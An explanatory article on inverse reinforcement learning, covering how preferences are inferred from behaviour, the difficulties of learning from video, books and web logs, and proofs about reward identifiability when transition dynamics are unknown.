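# Learning human preferences from video, text and logs

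## Inferring preferences from behaviour, and the appeal of passive records

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what a person wants from what the person does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function that scores each situation or move, and a machine learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the highest total. IRL infers the reward function from the behaviour. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the problem in 1998, and two years later he and Andrew Ng developed algorithms for it. By then, economists had worked on much the same problem for more than a decade, calling it dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both traditions and show that they arrived at the same formula for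 how people choose.

A preference is whatever a person wants or would choose, including on reflection; broad, lasting preferences are usually called values. Few preferences are easy to write down as a reward function. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a 2018 introduction to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), gives the example of a self-driving car. Its programmer would have to list every relevant behaviour and decide exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. The car could instead copy human drivers, an approach called imitation learning. But copied behaviour is a poor guide once circumstances change, whereas a reward function still ranks the options. Rawat and Rust give an economic example from Denmark, which has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that its past data provide little evidence about what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated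 Danish car owners' preferences and used them to compute how the owners would behave under tax rates the country had never tried.

### How the inference works

Steinhardt and Evans use driving to introduce the formal terms in their essay on the pitfalls of IRL, which the AI Alignment Forum republished in a series on value learning. When an expert parks a car, the *state* is everything about the situation at one moment that affects what happens next: the car's position, direction and speed, and the positions of the neighbouring cars. The *action* is what the driver does at that moment, such as turning the wheel or touching the brake. The *transition function*, written T(s′|s,a), gives the probability of each next state s′ when the driver takes action a in state s. For a car, the physics of steering and braking determines these probabilities.

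The driver's *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which she picks an action in each state. Her *reward function*, R, assigns each state, or each pair of state and action, a number for how much she wants it, such as a high number for a car parked straight in the bay and a low one for a scraped door. Sensors in the car can record a *state-action trajectory*, which lists each state and the action she took in it, in order: (s₀,a₀), (s₁,a₁), and so on. The usual form of IRL takes this trajectory and the transition function as known and infers R.

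In the Bayesian version, the observer begins with a prior, P(R), which says how plausible each reward function is before anyone has watched the driver. The trajectory then shifts those probabilities:

P(R | trajectory) ∝ P(R) × ∏ P(a|s,R)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and ∏ means that the observer multiplies together one term for every moment in the record. Each term, P(a|s,R), is the probability that a driver with reward function R would have taken the action this driver took. The observer therefore shifts weight towards reward functions that made her actions likely and away from the others. Multiplying the terms is valid only if each choice depends on the present state and nothing earlier, which is one reason the definition of a state has to be so inclusive.

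What remains is to say how a person with given wants chooses. If drivers always took the best action, a single slip would rule out the true reward function altogether. Most work therefore assumes a *softmax* rule, also called Boltzmann rationality, which Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state in its standard form:

P(a|s,R) = exp(β·Q(s,a)) ÷ [the sum of exp(β·Q(s,a′)) over every available action a′]

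Q(s,a) is the total reward the driver can expect if she takes action a now and acts as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for somewhat less than immediate ones. She is more likely to take better actions, so she makes large mistakes less often than small ones. β controls how closely her choices follow these values. She acts at random when β is zero, and gets closer to always taking the best action as β grows without limit.

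The transition function enters through Q, because what an action is worth depends on where it leads:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ × [the sum over next states s′ of T(s′|s,a) × V(s′)]

Here V(s′) is the reward she can expect from s′ onwards, and γ is a number between zero and one that discounts future reward.

Suppose the driver can back into a tight gap slowly, with a time penalty of 1 unit, or quickly, with no time penalty but a 30% chance of bumping the next car. The observer considers two reward functions equally likely. In one the driver is careful and the penalty for a bump is 10 units; in the other she is careless and it is 1. The expected reward for parking quickly is then −3 for the careful driver and −0.3 for the careless one, while the reward for parking slowly is −1 for both. Under the softmax rule with β = 1, the careful driver parks slowly 88% of the time and the careless one 33%. When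 the observer sees her park slowly once, the probability that she is careful rises from 50% to 73%. If she parks slowly at three such gaps, it reaches 95%.

If the gap were wider, so that the quick manoeuvre caused a bump only once in fifty attempts, and everything else stayed the same, the careful driver would go slowly 31% of the time and the careless one 27%. Seeing the slow manoeuvre would then raise the probability that the driver is careful from 50% to only 53%. The driver and her visible behaviour are the same as before, but the manoeuvre she did not choose is less likely to cause a bump. An observer who does not know how likely that bump was cannot tell how much her choice reveals.

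This is easy to miss because T seems to drop out of the formula. The full probability of the trajectory also includes the probability that each state followed from the last. Bajgar and colleagues point out that these factors are the same whatever the reward function, so they cancel and most authors omit them. But T is still part of Q. Strictly, the relevant T is the one the driver believes in, since a driver who thinks a gap is tight will behave as if it were. Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which Rawat and Rust call a strong assumption. They also cite a study by Anderson and colleagues that inferred beliefs instead of preferences. It assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game, and used their serves to infer what they believed about the effect of each serve.

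The softmax rule also deserves some suspicion, because it has two different justifications. Machine-learning researchers commonly derive it by assuming that the agent benefits from varying its choices, though Rawat and Rust remark that it is unclear why a person would care about that. Economists instead assume that people choose the best action every time, based on considerations the observer cannot see. If those considerations follow the extreme value distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the choices look to the observer exactly like softmax noise. On this second account, the "noise" is whatever the record left out, so the same person will look more erratic in a record that leaves out more.

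Setting β too low or too high causes problems, as Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student of Russell's, explained in the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences* (2018). A system that assumes people are more rational learns more from each choice, but one that assumes too much rationality can behave quite badly. He advised erring towards underestimating people's rationality, without getting it totally wrong. Even with the right β and unlimited data, several reward functions may explain the behaviour equally well. This is one reason Bajgar and colleagues keep a distribution over reward functions instead of settling on one best guess.

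### What the human record offers

Demonstrations like the parking session are expensive because someone has to recruit the driver, fit the sensors and choose the task. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes further and describes a learner that asks an expert for demonstrations in the settings expected to give the most information about the reward. A *passive record*, by contrast, is data on human behaviour that nobody made to teach a machine, such as a film, a novel or a website's usage log. A learner cannot query a passive record, but the record already exists, so nobody has to arrange a demonstration.

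Steinhardt and Evans begin with the advantages of such data. Supervised learning, the most common kind of machine learning, needs people to label many examples for each new task. For IRL, they write, "any record of human behavior is a potential data source". They mention Facebook's logs, with trillions of data points, and describe YouTube videos, history books and literature as a rich source of evidence about behaviour in real and imagined situations. The imagined situations are important because they include events a laboratory cannot stage, such as a famine or a thirty-year marriage, and people's preferences show most clearly when the stakes are high.

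Russell argues more broadly that, for machines to remain safe as they become more capable, their only objective should be to satisfy human preferences. They should begin uncertain about what these preferences are, and human behaviour should be their ultimate source of information about them. Bajgar and colleagues note that Bayesian IRL can implement these principles, because the prior expresses the machine's uncertainty and observed behaviour reduces it. Building such machines would require evidence about nearly everything people care about, which parking sessions will not provide.

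In his TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell (2017) gave the "massive amount of data" as a reason for optimism. He predicted that machines would come to read everything the human race has written, and joked that most of it is about people doing things and other people getting upset about it. A story often shows how others reacted to an action, which a log of one person's actions leaves out. The slides for another of his lectures, *AI: The Story So Far*, list human attitudes towards behaviour alongside the behaviour itself. In the terms of the formula, a reaction is an action by a second person, so it carries information about a second reward function. Reactions also help with the worry that a machine which learns from human conduct will learn to misbehave.

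Russell's answer to that worry is that the machine should infer the motive and need not copy the act. He imagines a passport official who takes bribes because he has a family to feed and children to send to school. A machine that understood him would help with the schooling rather than start taking bribes itself. Similarly, the Go champion Lee Sedol played a move that lost him a game against a computer, but that does not mean he wanted to lose. Russell said that a machine must work backwards through a model of human thinking, including its limits, to interpret such cases correctly, and he called that model very complicated. The softmax rule is a crude substitute for it because it treats a lost game as a random slip, although a weaker player's errors are not random.

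He returned to the subject in 2020 with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, in 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*. He said that people make this kind of inference constantly and with little effort. Someone walks up to a cash machine, presses some buttons and takes the money, and an onlooker sees a person getting cash. If the person steps back and does it all again, the onlooker wonders whether they are trying to get round the withdrawal limit. Then a camera comes into view, and the onlooker realises that the person is acting in a film. The onlooker needs no table of states and actions, but does rely on a lifetime's knowledge of what cash machines do and why people use them, which is knowledge of the transition function and a good prior.

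In Russell's account, people acquire such a prior partly from novels, where they watch characters make choices and the author sometimes states the motive. He suggested that machines could build a general prior about human preferences from books, then refine it for each individual through direct contact, for example on discovering that someone is a vegan who voted for Donald Trump. Books would supply only the prior, P(R), and the person's own behaviour could correct it if it was somewhat wrong. To get that prior, the machine would still have to make sense of the characters' choices, so it would still need to know what they did and what else they could have done.

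The record is also skewed. Asked at TED about machines that read literature, Russell said that books are very biased evidence because they are mostly about kings and princes and "elite white male people doing stuff". He thought a machine could allow for this, but said he did not expect the whole problem to be solved very quickly. The talk and the interview are arguments about what the human record contains, and neither includes an experiment testing whether an algorithm can extract it.

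How useful a passive record is depends in part on how closely it resembles the parking session, where sensors log the states and actions and a car simulator can serve as the transition function T. Steinhardt and Evans consider web logs the more promising kind of existing data, because a company can store both what the page displayed and what the user clicked. Films and histories, they say, show only part of the state and do not separate actions from everything else. They also ask whether the data follow the same person long enough to reveal a plan, since a student's evenings of study are hard to explain unless the data also include the exam. A screen recording falls between a web log and a film, because it captures the whole display but shows a click only through its visible effects.

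| Record | State | Action | Transition function | Same person over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving simulator | Yes, for the driving task | Yes: signals to wheel and pedals | Yes: the simulator itself | For the length of the session |
| Web log | What the page displayed, but not the user's wider situation | Yes: clicks and scrolling | In part: how the site responds, but not what follows offline | Often for years, but only online |
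| Screen recording | What the screen showed | Only through visible effects | No, unless someone can rerun the software | For the length of the recording |
| Film | What the camera framed, with jumps between scenes | Visible in part, mixed with everything else that moves | No | For the length of the story, with gaps |
| Written history | What the writer chose to describe | Often named, but mixed with events and interpretation | No: at most the writer's view of causes | Sometimes for a whole life, mainly for the prominent |

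## The argument that video and books do not fit the method

In 2017 the machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans argued that YouTube videos and history books do not fit the usual form of IRL. Each frame or sentence is only a partial observation of the state. The data also don't include the transition function T for the lives of the people involved, or label which recorded changes are those people's actions.

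Each term P(a|s,R) needs a state and an action, so someone must first build a model that turns video frames or sentences into states and actions. Steinhardt and Evans considered this a hard technical problem. They also argued that any such model contains assumptions about how people's values show in their behaviour, a point that depends less on the technology of 2017.

### Two pilots in a cockpit

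Their example is a video of two co-pilots flying a plane. The frames show little of the state and often jump forward in time. If the film cuts from take-off to a storm, everything the pilots decided in between is missing. The observer has to consider every trajectory that could have produced the footage:

P(film | R) = [the sum, over possible trajectories, of P(film | trajectory) × P(trajectory | R)]

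The transition probabilities T cancel out when sensors record the trajectory, but not when the observer has a film, because the trajectories consistent with the film can contain different transitions. The observer needs T to work out both what happened and what the pilots could expect from each action. The observer also needs P(film | trajectory), a model of what the camera would show and what the editor would keep.

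The pilots' actions can be very small. A nudge of the controls or a nod to the other pilot may matter more than anything else in the scene. Turbulence also moves the pilots' heads, so an observer must already understand a good deal about cockpits to count a nod as an action but not a jolt.

Suppose someone attacks one of the pilots, and he hits back by reflex. An observer who treats the blow as a choice will shift towards reward functions that make hitting the attacker worthwhile, while one who treats it as a reflex will learn nothing about the pilot's values. Steinhardt and Evans remark that philosophers and neuroscientists might investigate whether the blow was a choice by considering the mental processes that came before it.

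An off-the-shelf action classifier, a program that puts labels such as "punching" on video clips, labels the blow without any such investigation. If that label is entered in the formula as an action, the blow is treated as chosen. A separate label for reflexes would not solve the problem, since whoever labelled the training clips had to decide which blows were reflexes. IRL cannot correct the mistake afterwards, because its data never include the mental processes that connect what the pilot wants with what his arm does.

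Attacks in a cockpit are rare, but habit, panic and obedience raise the same difficulty. *Data for IRL*, a later study from a summer research programme of the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative, gives the example of social norms. People often follow a norm even when their own values favour acting differently, and a learner that has no information about the norm cannot distinguish its effect on behaviour from that of the person's values.

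A system that copies the pilots instead of inferring their rewards still has these problems, because it must recognise what they did. It must also find a use for the copied behaviour. Steinhardt and Evans point out that a software agent would never perform most of the actions in films and books, and that even driving from the 1930s is an awkward guide for a self-driving car.

### Plans and beliefs that the record leaves out

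Even a record with clear actions may cover too little of each person's life. Internet services hold many short snapshots of different people, but rarely have records of one person's life, online and off, over many years. Econometricians call the short kind repeated cross-sections and the long kind panel data, and they have found it difficult to use cross-sections to infer what individuals did. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a campaign speech after which Hillary Clinton's support rises by 2 percentage points. The polls would look the same whether 2% of people switched to her from Donald Trump, or 6% switched to her and 4% switched away. If half the students in a set of snapshots are studying and half are in the pub, they may want different things, or they may all want a degree and be at different points in the term.

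Longer records create another difficulty, because a wrong theory of what someone wants can predict his behaviour better than the right one. For example, someone might spend 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. The theory that he enjoys boring tasks correctly predicts his behaviour on 99 of the 100 days. The theory that he is working towards the goal could predict all 100 correctly, but it is more complicated, and a few small errors would bring it below 99.

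The Bayesian formula does not remove the difficulty. Suppose the enjoyment theory gives a 99% probability to the boring task every day, and so only 1% to what he does on day 100. The probability it gives to the whole record is 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.0037. Suppose the goal theory is right about his motive but a little vague about his habits, allowing for days off or a loss of nerve, so that it gives 94% to what he actually does each day. It then gives the whole record a probability of 0.94¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0021. An observer who began with no preference between the theories would favour the wrong one by 1.8 to 1. If the goal theory gave 95% each day, the observer would favour it by 1.6 to 1, so a change of one percentage point in a model of his daily routine reverses the conclusion about what he wants from his life.

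Steinhardt and Evans considered the obvious reply that people study differently for an exam than for pleasure, so a theory that includes the exam should predict the details better. They answered with a precedent from language modelling. Linguistic theory held that sentences have a tree structure, but the models that predicted text best didn't use trees and predicted each word from the words just before it. The precedent looks weaker now. Today's language models still have no trees built in, but they predict text far better than the old word-counting models, partly by using connections across long passages. Long-range structure can therefore improve prediction, given enough data. A learner would still need records that show the long-range structure of a person's life, and a record that stops on day 60 doesn't contain the goal.

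The error matters once circumstances change. A learner that has concluded that the man enjoys the boring task will predict that he carries on with it even after someone offers him a shortcut to the goal. Changing the circumstances can therefore test a theory of motive. Rawat and Rust cite field experiments in which researchers estimated preferences from a control group, then accurately predicted how a treatment group would change its behaviour. A wrong theory of motive would probably have failed there. Passive records contain such changes in circumstances only by luck, for instance when a price jumps or a law comes into force.

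People's beliefs are also missing from the data. If someone walks to a café without knowing it has closed, a learner that assumes he knew will infer that he wanted a walk, when he actually wanted a drink. Someone else takes a drug widely known not to work. She may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want its side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference.

Steinhardt and Evans also ran a small simulation in which the learner has the right actions and the right facts but the wrong theory of how people decide. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last possible day. One learner assumed that she was rational apart from random noise. After she had waited six days, it was very confident that she did not care about the task, because a rational person who cared would have done it on the first day. When she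 finally did it, the learner's estimate jumped back to roughly where it had started, because it could explain the delay only as very noisy behaviour. The researchers already knew which human weakness to include in a second learner, so they allowed for Alice giving too much weight to immediate costs, a pattern called hyperbolic discounting. That learner never became confident that she did not care.

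### Predicting people and learning what they value

In all these cases a better theory of the person would make better predictions in at least some situations, but this is not true of the essay's most radical example. Bob is a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about his health or is sure he would relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behavior well across a wide range of real and hypothetical situations. Steinhardt and Evans nevertheless think it may be false, and that a machine assisting Bob should not offer him cigarettes at random moments. They conclude that standard IRL would miss a person's true values even with data from infinitely many random hypothetical scenarios, and that predicting actions is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for learning values.

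One could object that Bob does prefer to smoke and merely wishes he were different. On this view his behaviour is accurate evidence of his preferences, and describing other values as his "true" ones brings in someone's disapproval of smoking without admitting it. The objection is strong if a preference is whatever drives behaviour, but weaker if preferences include what a person would choose on reflection. Steinhardt and Evans turn to this second sense at the end, where they describe a view on which people choose more in keeping with their values when they take their time, consult experts or try the options first. A learner that could predict those choices would have learned what it needed. However, a passive record seldom shows how carefully anyone thought before acting, and Steinhardt and Evans say that turning the idea into a workable and safe algorithm remains a challenge.

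*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) states a related claim precisely. Suppose two possible worlds would produce the same archive of a person's life, however long it runs, but the person's preferred action differs between them. For example, Bob might like being a smoker in one world and wish he weren't one in the other. A procedure that uses only the archive must behave identically in both worlds, so however much of this data it has, it will be wrong at least half the time in at least one of them.

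The proof is short and depends almost entirely on the premise that the two archives are identical. According to the paper, the two worlds could be told apart with reliable declarations of preference, interventions, or a justified reason to rule one of them out. Some passive records contain declarations. Bob's cigarette purchases may look the same in both worlds, but his letters to his sister may differ. Books and films therefore have an advantage over the state-action trajectories that IRL was built for, provided that Bob is not also deceiving himself in his letters.

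### What better perception would solve

Steinhardt and Evans called inferring actions from text or video a challenging problem, but they were describing the tools of 2017. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes models that train on footage with labelled actions, then fill in the missing actions in passive footage. It warns that these models need enough labels and that different actions can produce similar outcomes. Their basic description of the problem still holds. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026), which uses videos of people to train robots, still distinguishes the full state from what one camera sees and notes that a video shows only the visual effects of an action.

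Perfect perception would let a machine list every object and movement in a film, which would solve the problem of the nod and the nudge. The list would show exactly how the pilot's fist moved, but not whether he chose to move it. It also would not show that the man arriving at the dark café expected it to be open. The film might contain clues, since people who find a door locked tend to rattle it and swear. Human viewers use such clues all the time, but they combine them with a theory of what people believe and want, which the list does not include.

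Rohin Shah, in a note introducing the republished essay, observed that short-term data would be no problem for a learner that had the person's entire policy. A policy specifies what the person would do in every state, including those he never meets. It would include what the man with the boring task would do if someone offered him a shortcut, and what the café visitor would do if someone told him the café had closed.

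| Example | Perfect perception of the recorded scenes | The person's entire policy as well |
|---|---|---|
| A nod or a nudge | Solves it | Solves it |
| Cuts between scenes | Does not help: nobody filmed the missing hour | Largely solves it |
| The reflex blow | Gives the movement, but not whether he chose it | Helps: it reveals whether he holds back when the stakes change |
| 99 boring days | Helps only if the record reaches day 100 | Solves it: he takes the shortcut |
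| The closed café | Gives clues at most | Largely solves it: he stays at home once he knows |
| Bob the smoker | Does not help | Does not help, if Steinhardt and Evans are right |

Shah's remark shows that only some of the objections are about the amount of data. It helps little in practice, because no archive contains an entire policy. Even an entire policy combines the effects of what a person wants, what they believe and how well they plan. Rawat and Rust explain that behaviour alone does not determine both rewards and beliefs, so the researcher has to assume something about one to learn the other.

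*Data for IRL*, which describes its subject as widely neglected except in the essay by Steinhardt and Evans, tests some of that essay's worries in toy worlds. In one, an agent must fetch a key from one corner before it can open a chest in another, and the record leaves out whether the agent has the key. Maximum entropy IRL, a common algorithm, placed reward along the agent's path and missed the connection between the key and the chest. A close relative, maximum causal entropy IRL, did much better on the same task. So what looks like a defect of the data can be partly a defect of the algorithm, though according to the study, the better algorithm does not solve the problem of missing features in general.

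The study then offers some self-described armchair reasoning about the data that IRL would need. People apply their values differently in different settings, so the data should cover many settings, and scraping social media would not be enough. Values also change, so the data must be kept up to date. Few people today would want a machine that acted on the values of 1522. More hopefully, people share many values, and what a machine learns from one person can serve as a starting point for the next.

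A reader named Erik replied that these problems are not equally serious. He thought the central ones were that people plan badly and do not know everything the machine knows, and that these might be extremely hard to overcome. He did not consider dependence on context a crucial obstacle. The author agreed. If they are right, collecting more film and books would mostly address the lesser problems. Erik also suggested testing early whether the approach is hopeless by asking how much a slightly wrong model of human planning distorts the inferred reward.

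### What a wrong assumption costs

Steinhardt and Evans could not have answered that by adding examples. The closed café example proves that a learner can go wrong by assuming people have full knowledge. It does not show how often people walk to closed cafés, or how far a few such walks would distort an estimate based on thousands of outings. Conceptual arguments like this are good for finding a method's hidden assumptions, but measuring how much error those assumptions cause takes proofs and experiments.

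They warned that a learner may think a person had an option that was not available. For example, a viewer who does not know that the pilot's radio is dead may decide that the pilot does not want help. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examined mistakes about what a person could have chosen and found that some did little harm. In the most extreme case, the person's choice was the worst, under the true reward, of the options the learner assumed were available, so the learner moved strongly towards the opposite of what the person wanted. The paper suggests that designers may be able to limit the damage by erring systematically towards the milder kinds of mistake.

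When a learner infers a person's preferences, a wrong model of how the person plans does more harm than the poor planning itself. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared learners that knew how a simulated person was irrational with learners that always assumed the standard softmax rule. Wrongly assuming softmax hurt the inference far more than the differences between kinds of irrationality did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a better one lies beyond their planning horizon, and the softmax learner infers that the nearby reward is almost as good.

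The evidence from proofs is more mixed. Skalse and Abate, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the link between human preferences and behaviour is much more complex than any current model, so every model is wrong to some degree. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) concludes that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, agree about the worst case. They prove that, when actions are continuous, the learner can infer a badly wrong reward even if the person's behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model. But in their proof the person departs from the model at exactly the actions the learner observes, which they think is unlikely in practice.

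Under an extra condition they prove something more encouraging:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average error in the model of the person

Halving the error in the model then halves the limit on the error in the reward. The constant c reflects how sharply the person's choices distinguish one reward function from another. When very different reward functions lead to nearly the same choices, as they do on the 99 boring days, c is close to zero and the guarantee is almost useless. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data single out one best reward function, which excludes cases where several fit equally well. In their experiments, with simulated biases and with real people playing a Moon-landing game, small errors in the model did not produce large errors in the reward.

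Work on the obstacles Erik named is still at an early stage. Rawat and Rust find relatively little research on inferring the rewards of people who optimise imperfectly. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study a person who is still learning how to act well, and find guarantees for some settings and algorithms and impossibility results for others. Hong and colleagues gave their learners the states and actions directly, so their encouraging results measure the error caused by a wrong theory of the person, but not the errors a machine would make in extracting states and actions from video.

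## Proofs about rewards when the transition function is unknown

A woman walks to work through a park by one of two paths, and on 73% of mornings she takes the left one. The natural logarithm of her odds, ln(0.73 ÷ 0.27), is about 1. Suppose she follows the softmax rule with β = 1, and the only thing she cares about on the way is a bakery on the far side. Neither path always leads there, because the park-keeper locks different gates each day and she finds out which only when she reaches them. Under the softmax rule, the log-odds equal the difference in value between the two actions, so:

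1 = (p_left − p_right) × R

R is her reward for reaching the bakery, and p_left and p_right are her chances of reaching it by each path. These chances are the transition function T. An observer who has only a list of her choices does not know them, and several values fit:

| Chance by the left path | Chance by the right path | Gap | Inferred R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.2 | 5 |
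| 40% | 60% | −0.2 | −5 |

She makes the same choices in every row, but in the last one she is trying to avoid the bakery. Watching her for another thousand mornings would let the observer estimate the 73% more precisely but learn nothing about the gap. A reward function is *identifiable* if no other reward function would explain unlimited data of the same kind equally well. Her reward function is not identifiable from her choices alone.

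### What stays open when the transition function is known

Knowing the gates would settle R only because the example assumes that nothing but the bakery matters to her. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, drop that assumption. They take a softmax agent who benefits from varying its choices, give the observer both T and the agent's exact policy π, and ask which reward functions would produce that policy. The answer is every function of this form:

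R(s,a) = [ln π(a|s) ÷ β] + v(s) − γ × [the sum over next states s′ of T(s′|s,a) × v(s′)]

π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and v can be any function that gives each state a number. For each v, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy and makes v(s) the value of state s.

Behaviour leaves much of the reward function undetermined because it provides too few independent numbers. With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward function consists of 40 numbers. The 4 choice probabilities in each state must add up to one, so behaviour provides only 3 independent numbers per state, or 30 in all. This leaves 10 degrees of freedom in the reward function, one for each state.

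Behaviour reveals how much better one action is than another in the same state, but not how good it is to be in that state. Suppose someone paid the woman £10 whenever she entered the park and took it back, with a little interest to offset her discounting, whenever she left. The two payments would cancel out on every walk, so she would have no reason to walk differently, and an observer could not tell from her walks whether she was being paid. Cao and colleagues note that many IRL methods tacitly resolve this ambiguity by treating v as constant, which amounts to assuming that the person cares only about immediate rewards.

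The ambiguity doesn't affect predictions while T stays the same, because every reward function in the family leads to the same choices. If T changes, the last term of the formula changes too, and the reward functions can then predict different choices. If the observer doesn't know T, each candidate T yields its own family of reward functions.

### The same wants in two environments

The woman may also like the left path for its own sake, by an amount x. Then 1 = x + 0.5R when the gap is 0.5, and one equation cannot determine two unknowns. Suppose the park-keeper then changes his habits, so that the right path becomes the better route to the bakery and the gap becomes −0.5. If she now takes the left path on only 27% of mornings, her log-odds are −1, so x = 0 and R = 2, which means she chose the left path only for the bread. If she carries on as before, x = 1 and R = 0, so she just likes the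 path. If she takes each path half the time, x = 0.5 and R = 1.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose two softmax agents share a reward function but face different transition functions or discount the future at different rates. An observer who knows both policies can recover the reward function up to a constant if, roughly, no adjustment of the state values in one environment can mimic an adjustment in the other, except for adding a constant. Not knowing the constant doesn't matter, because adding the same number to every reward doesn't change either agent's choices.

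That condition is hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) restated it as a count of independent equations in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. With n states there are 2n unknown state values, n for each environment. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the two transition functions give 2n − 1 independent equations relating these values. The missing equation corresponds to the harmless constant. Their test extends to three or more agents. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states, they found the required 35 equations every time. They also recovered the reward in a grid of 100 squares by comparing an agent that slipped on 40% of moves with one that slipped on 20%.

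A deadline can sometimes replace the second environment. Cao and colleagues show that if the reward for each action stays the same throughout, and the observer knows what the person gains at the end, the changes in behaviour as the deadline approaches can identify the reward up to a constant. This requires many runs against the same deadline, with actions that lead to sufficiently varied routes through the states. An archive of timed games might meet these requirements, but most situations in a person's life aren't repeated.

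Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of agents can identify the reward if the state includes an *exogenous variable*, meaning one that changes regardless of what anyone does, such as the weather. The woman cannot affect the weather, so her choices show only how it changes her preferences between the paths, not how much she values a sunny day in itself. Almost any record of real life includes such variables.

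Passive records also tend to fail the theorem's other conditions. The observer must know T in both environments, but a film does not supply it for either. The reward must be the same in both, so comparing a Parisian with a farmer in Kansas means assuming they want the same things. Rolland and colleagues suggest following one person while the environment changes, which suits a long usage log better than a film. But a change large enough to be informative, such as a war or the birth of a child, may well also change what the person wants.

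### Estimating the transition function from the record

If the record includes actions and their results, an observer can estimate T by counting. Cao and colleagues divide the number of times that action a in state s led to s′ by the number of times the person took a in s. This estimate converges on the true T provided that every combination of state and action keeps recurring. A softmax agent gives every action some probability, so every combination will keep recurring as long as the agent can get from any state to any other. An observer can't make these counts from a film with unlabelled actions.

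The estimate can take a long time to become accurate. Suppose that over 100 mornings the woman goes left 73 times and reaches the bakery on 66 of them, and goes right 27 times and reaches it on 11. The estimated gap is 0.50, which gives R = 2, but the 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 0.30 to 0.69. Even if we knew that the log-odds of her going left were exactly 1, R could be anywhere from 1.4 to 3.3. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from having only 27 walks on the path she likes less.

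People's strongest preferences are the hardest to study this way. If one action is worth 10 units more than another, a softmax agent with β = 1 takes the worse one about once in 22,000 choices, so the record contains almost no evidence of where the worse action leads, even though that is why the agent avoids it. The problem is severe in history books, since a chronicle of a king's surrender can't record what would have happened had he fought on. Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help if they never show the result of a rejected option.

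Other people's records can help an observer learn T, because T is a property of the park rather than of the woman. An observer who has never seen her reach the end of the right path can learn where it leads by watching other walkers take it. This works better for paths and prices, which are much the same for everyone, than for job offers or marriage proposals, where the outcome depends more on the person.

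Estimating T also complicates the theorem about two environments. Rolland and colleagues warn that the number of independent equations is very sensitive to small errors, so a noisy estimate of T can pass their test when the true T would fail it. They therefore derive a safety margin that grows with the estimation error, and halving that error takes roughly four times as much data.

### Inferring rewards and dynamics together

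Counting leaves out some of the evidence about T. If experienced hikers always walk round a forest, their detours suggest that it is hard to cross, even if nobody on record has tried. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) use this evidence by searching for the reward function and the transition function that together make the whole record most probable. They distinguish the real T from the person's beliefs about T, but assume in their experiment that the two are the same.

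They tested the method on simulated walkers in a grid laid over a satellite image. Steps succeeded 80% of the time on open ground and 30% in the forest. The algorithm learned 45 parameters for the dynamics and 2 for the reward, one for the brightness of the terrain and one for reaching the goal. It estimated the dynamics more accurately than counting did, predicted the walkers' behavior better than two standard IRL methods and needed far fewer demonstrations. The advantage carried over to a second satellite image.

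The hikers might, however, avoid the forest because they dislike forests. Herman and colleagues restricted the reward to two known features, which left much less room for that explanation than a record of ordinary life would. The learner in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) has more freedom. It infers an expert's reward together with the expert's beliefs about T, starting from a prior that the beliefs are accurate, and a single setting controls the strength of that prior.

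In a grid of 25 squares, an expert walked from one corner to the opposite one, and diagonal moves were impossible. With a very weak prior, which Wei and colleagues say corresponds roughly to the method of Herman's team, the learner inferred diagonal shortcuts, mostly towards the goal, and high rewards on squares far from the goal. A learner cannot easily distinguish a person who wants something badly from one who is too optimistic about getting it, since both will try. Stronger priors made the shortcuts rarer and the inferred reward more accurate.

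Wei and colleagues tested their two algorithms on simulated walking and running robots, using 10 expert demonstrations and a larger collection of other movements for learning the physics. The algorithms beat the earlier methods in six of nine settings and came close to the best in two more. The scores measure how well the robots moved, so they are weaker evidence that the inferred reward was right. The prior also treats false beliefs as unlikely, though they are one of the most awkward cases in passive records. A learner with this prior will conclude that the man at the closed café wanted a walk, even if he went because he thought the café was open.

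In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine reverse the order and infer beliefs before rewards. In the bakery equation, if the observer knew that R = 2, log-odds of 1 would imply that the woman believes the gap to be 0.5. Their algorithm similarly finds the beliefs about T that make a person's actions look sensible in tasks with known rewards, then uses those beliefs to interpret what the person does when the goal is unknown. The researchers also assume that they know the real T.

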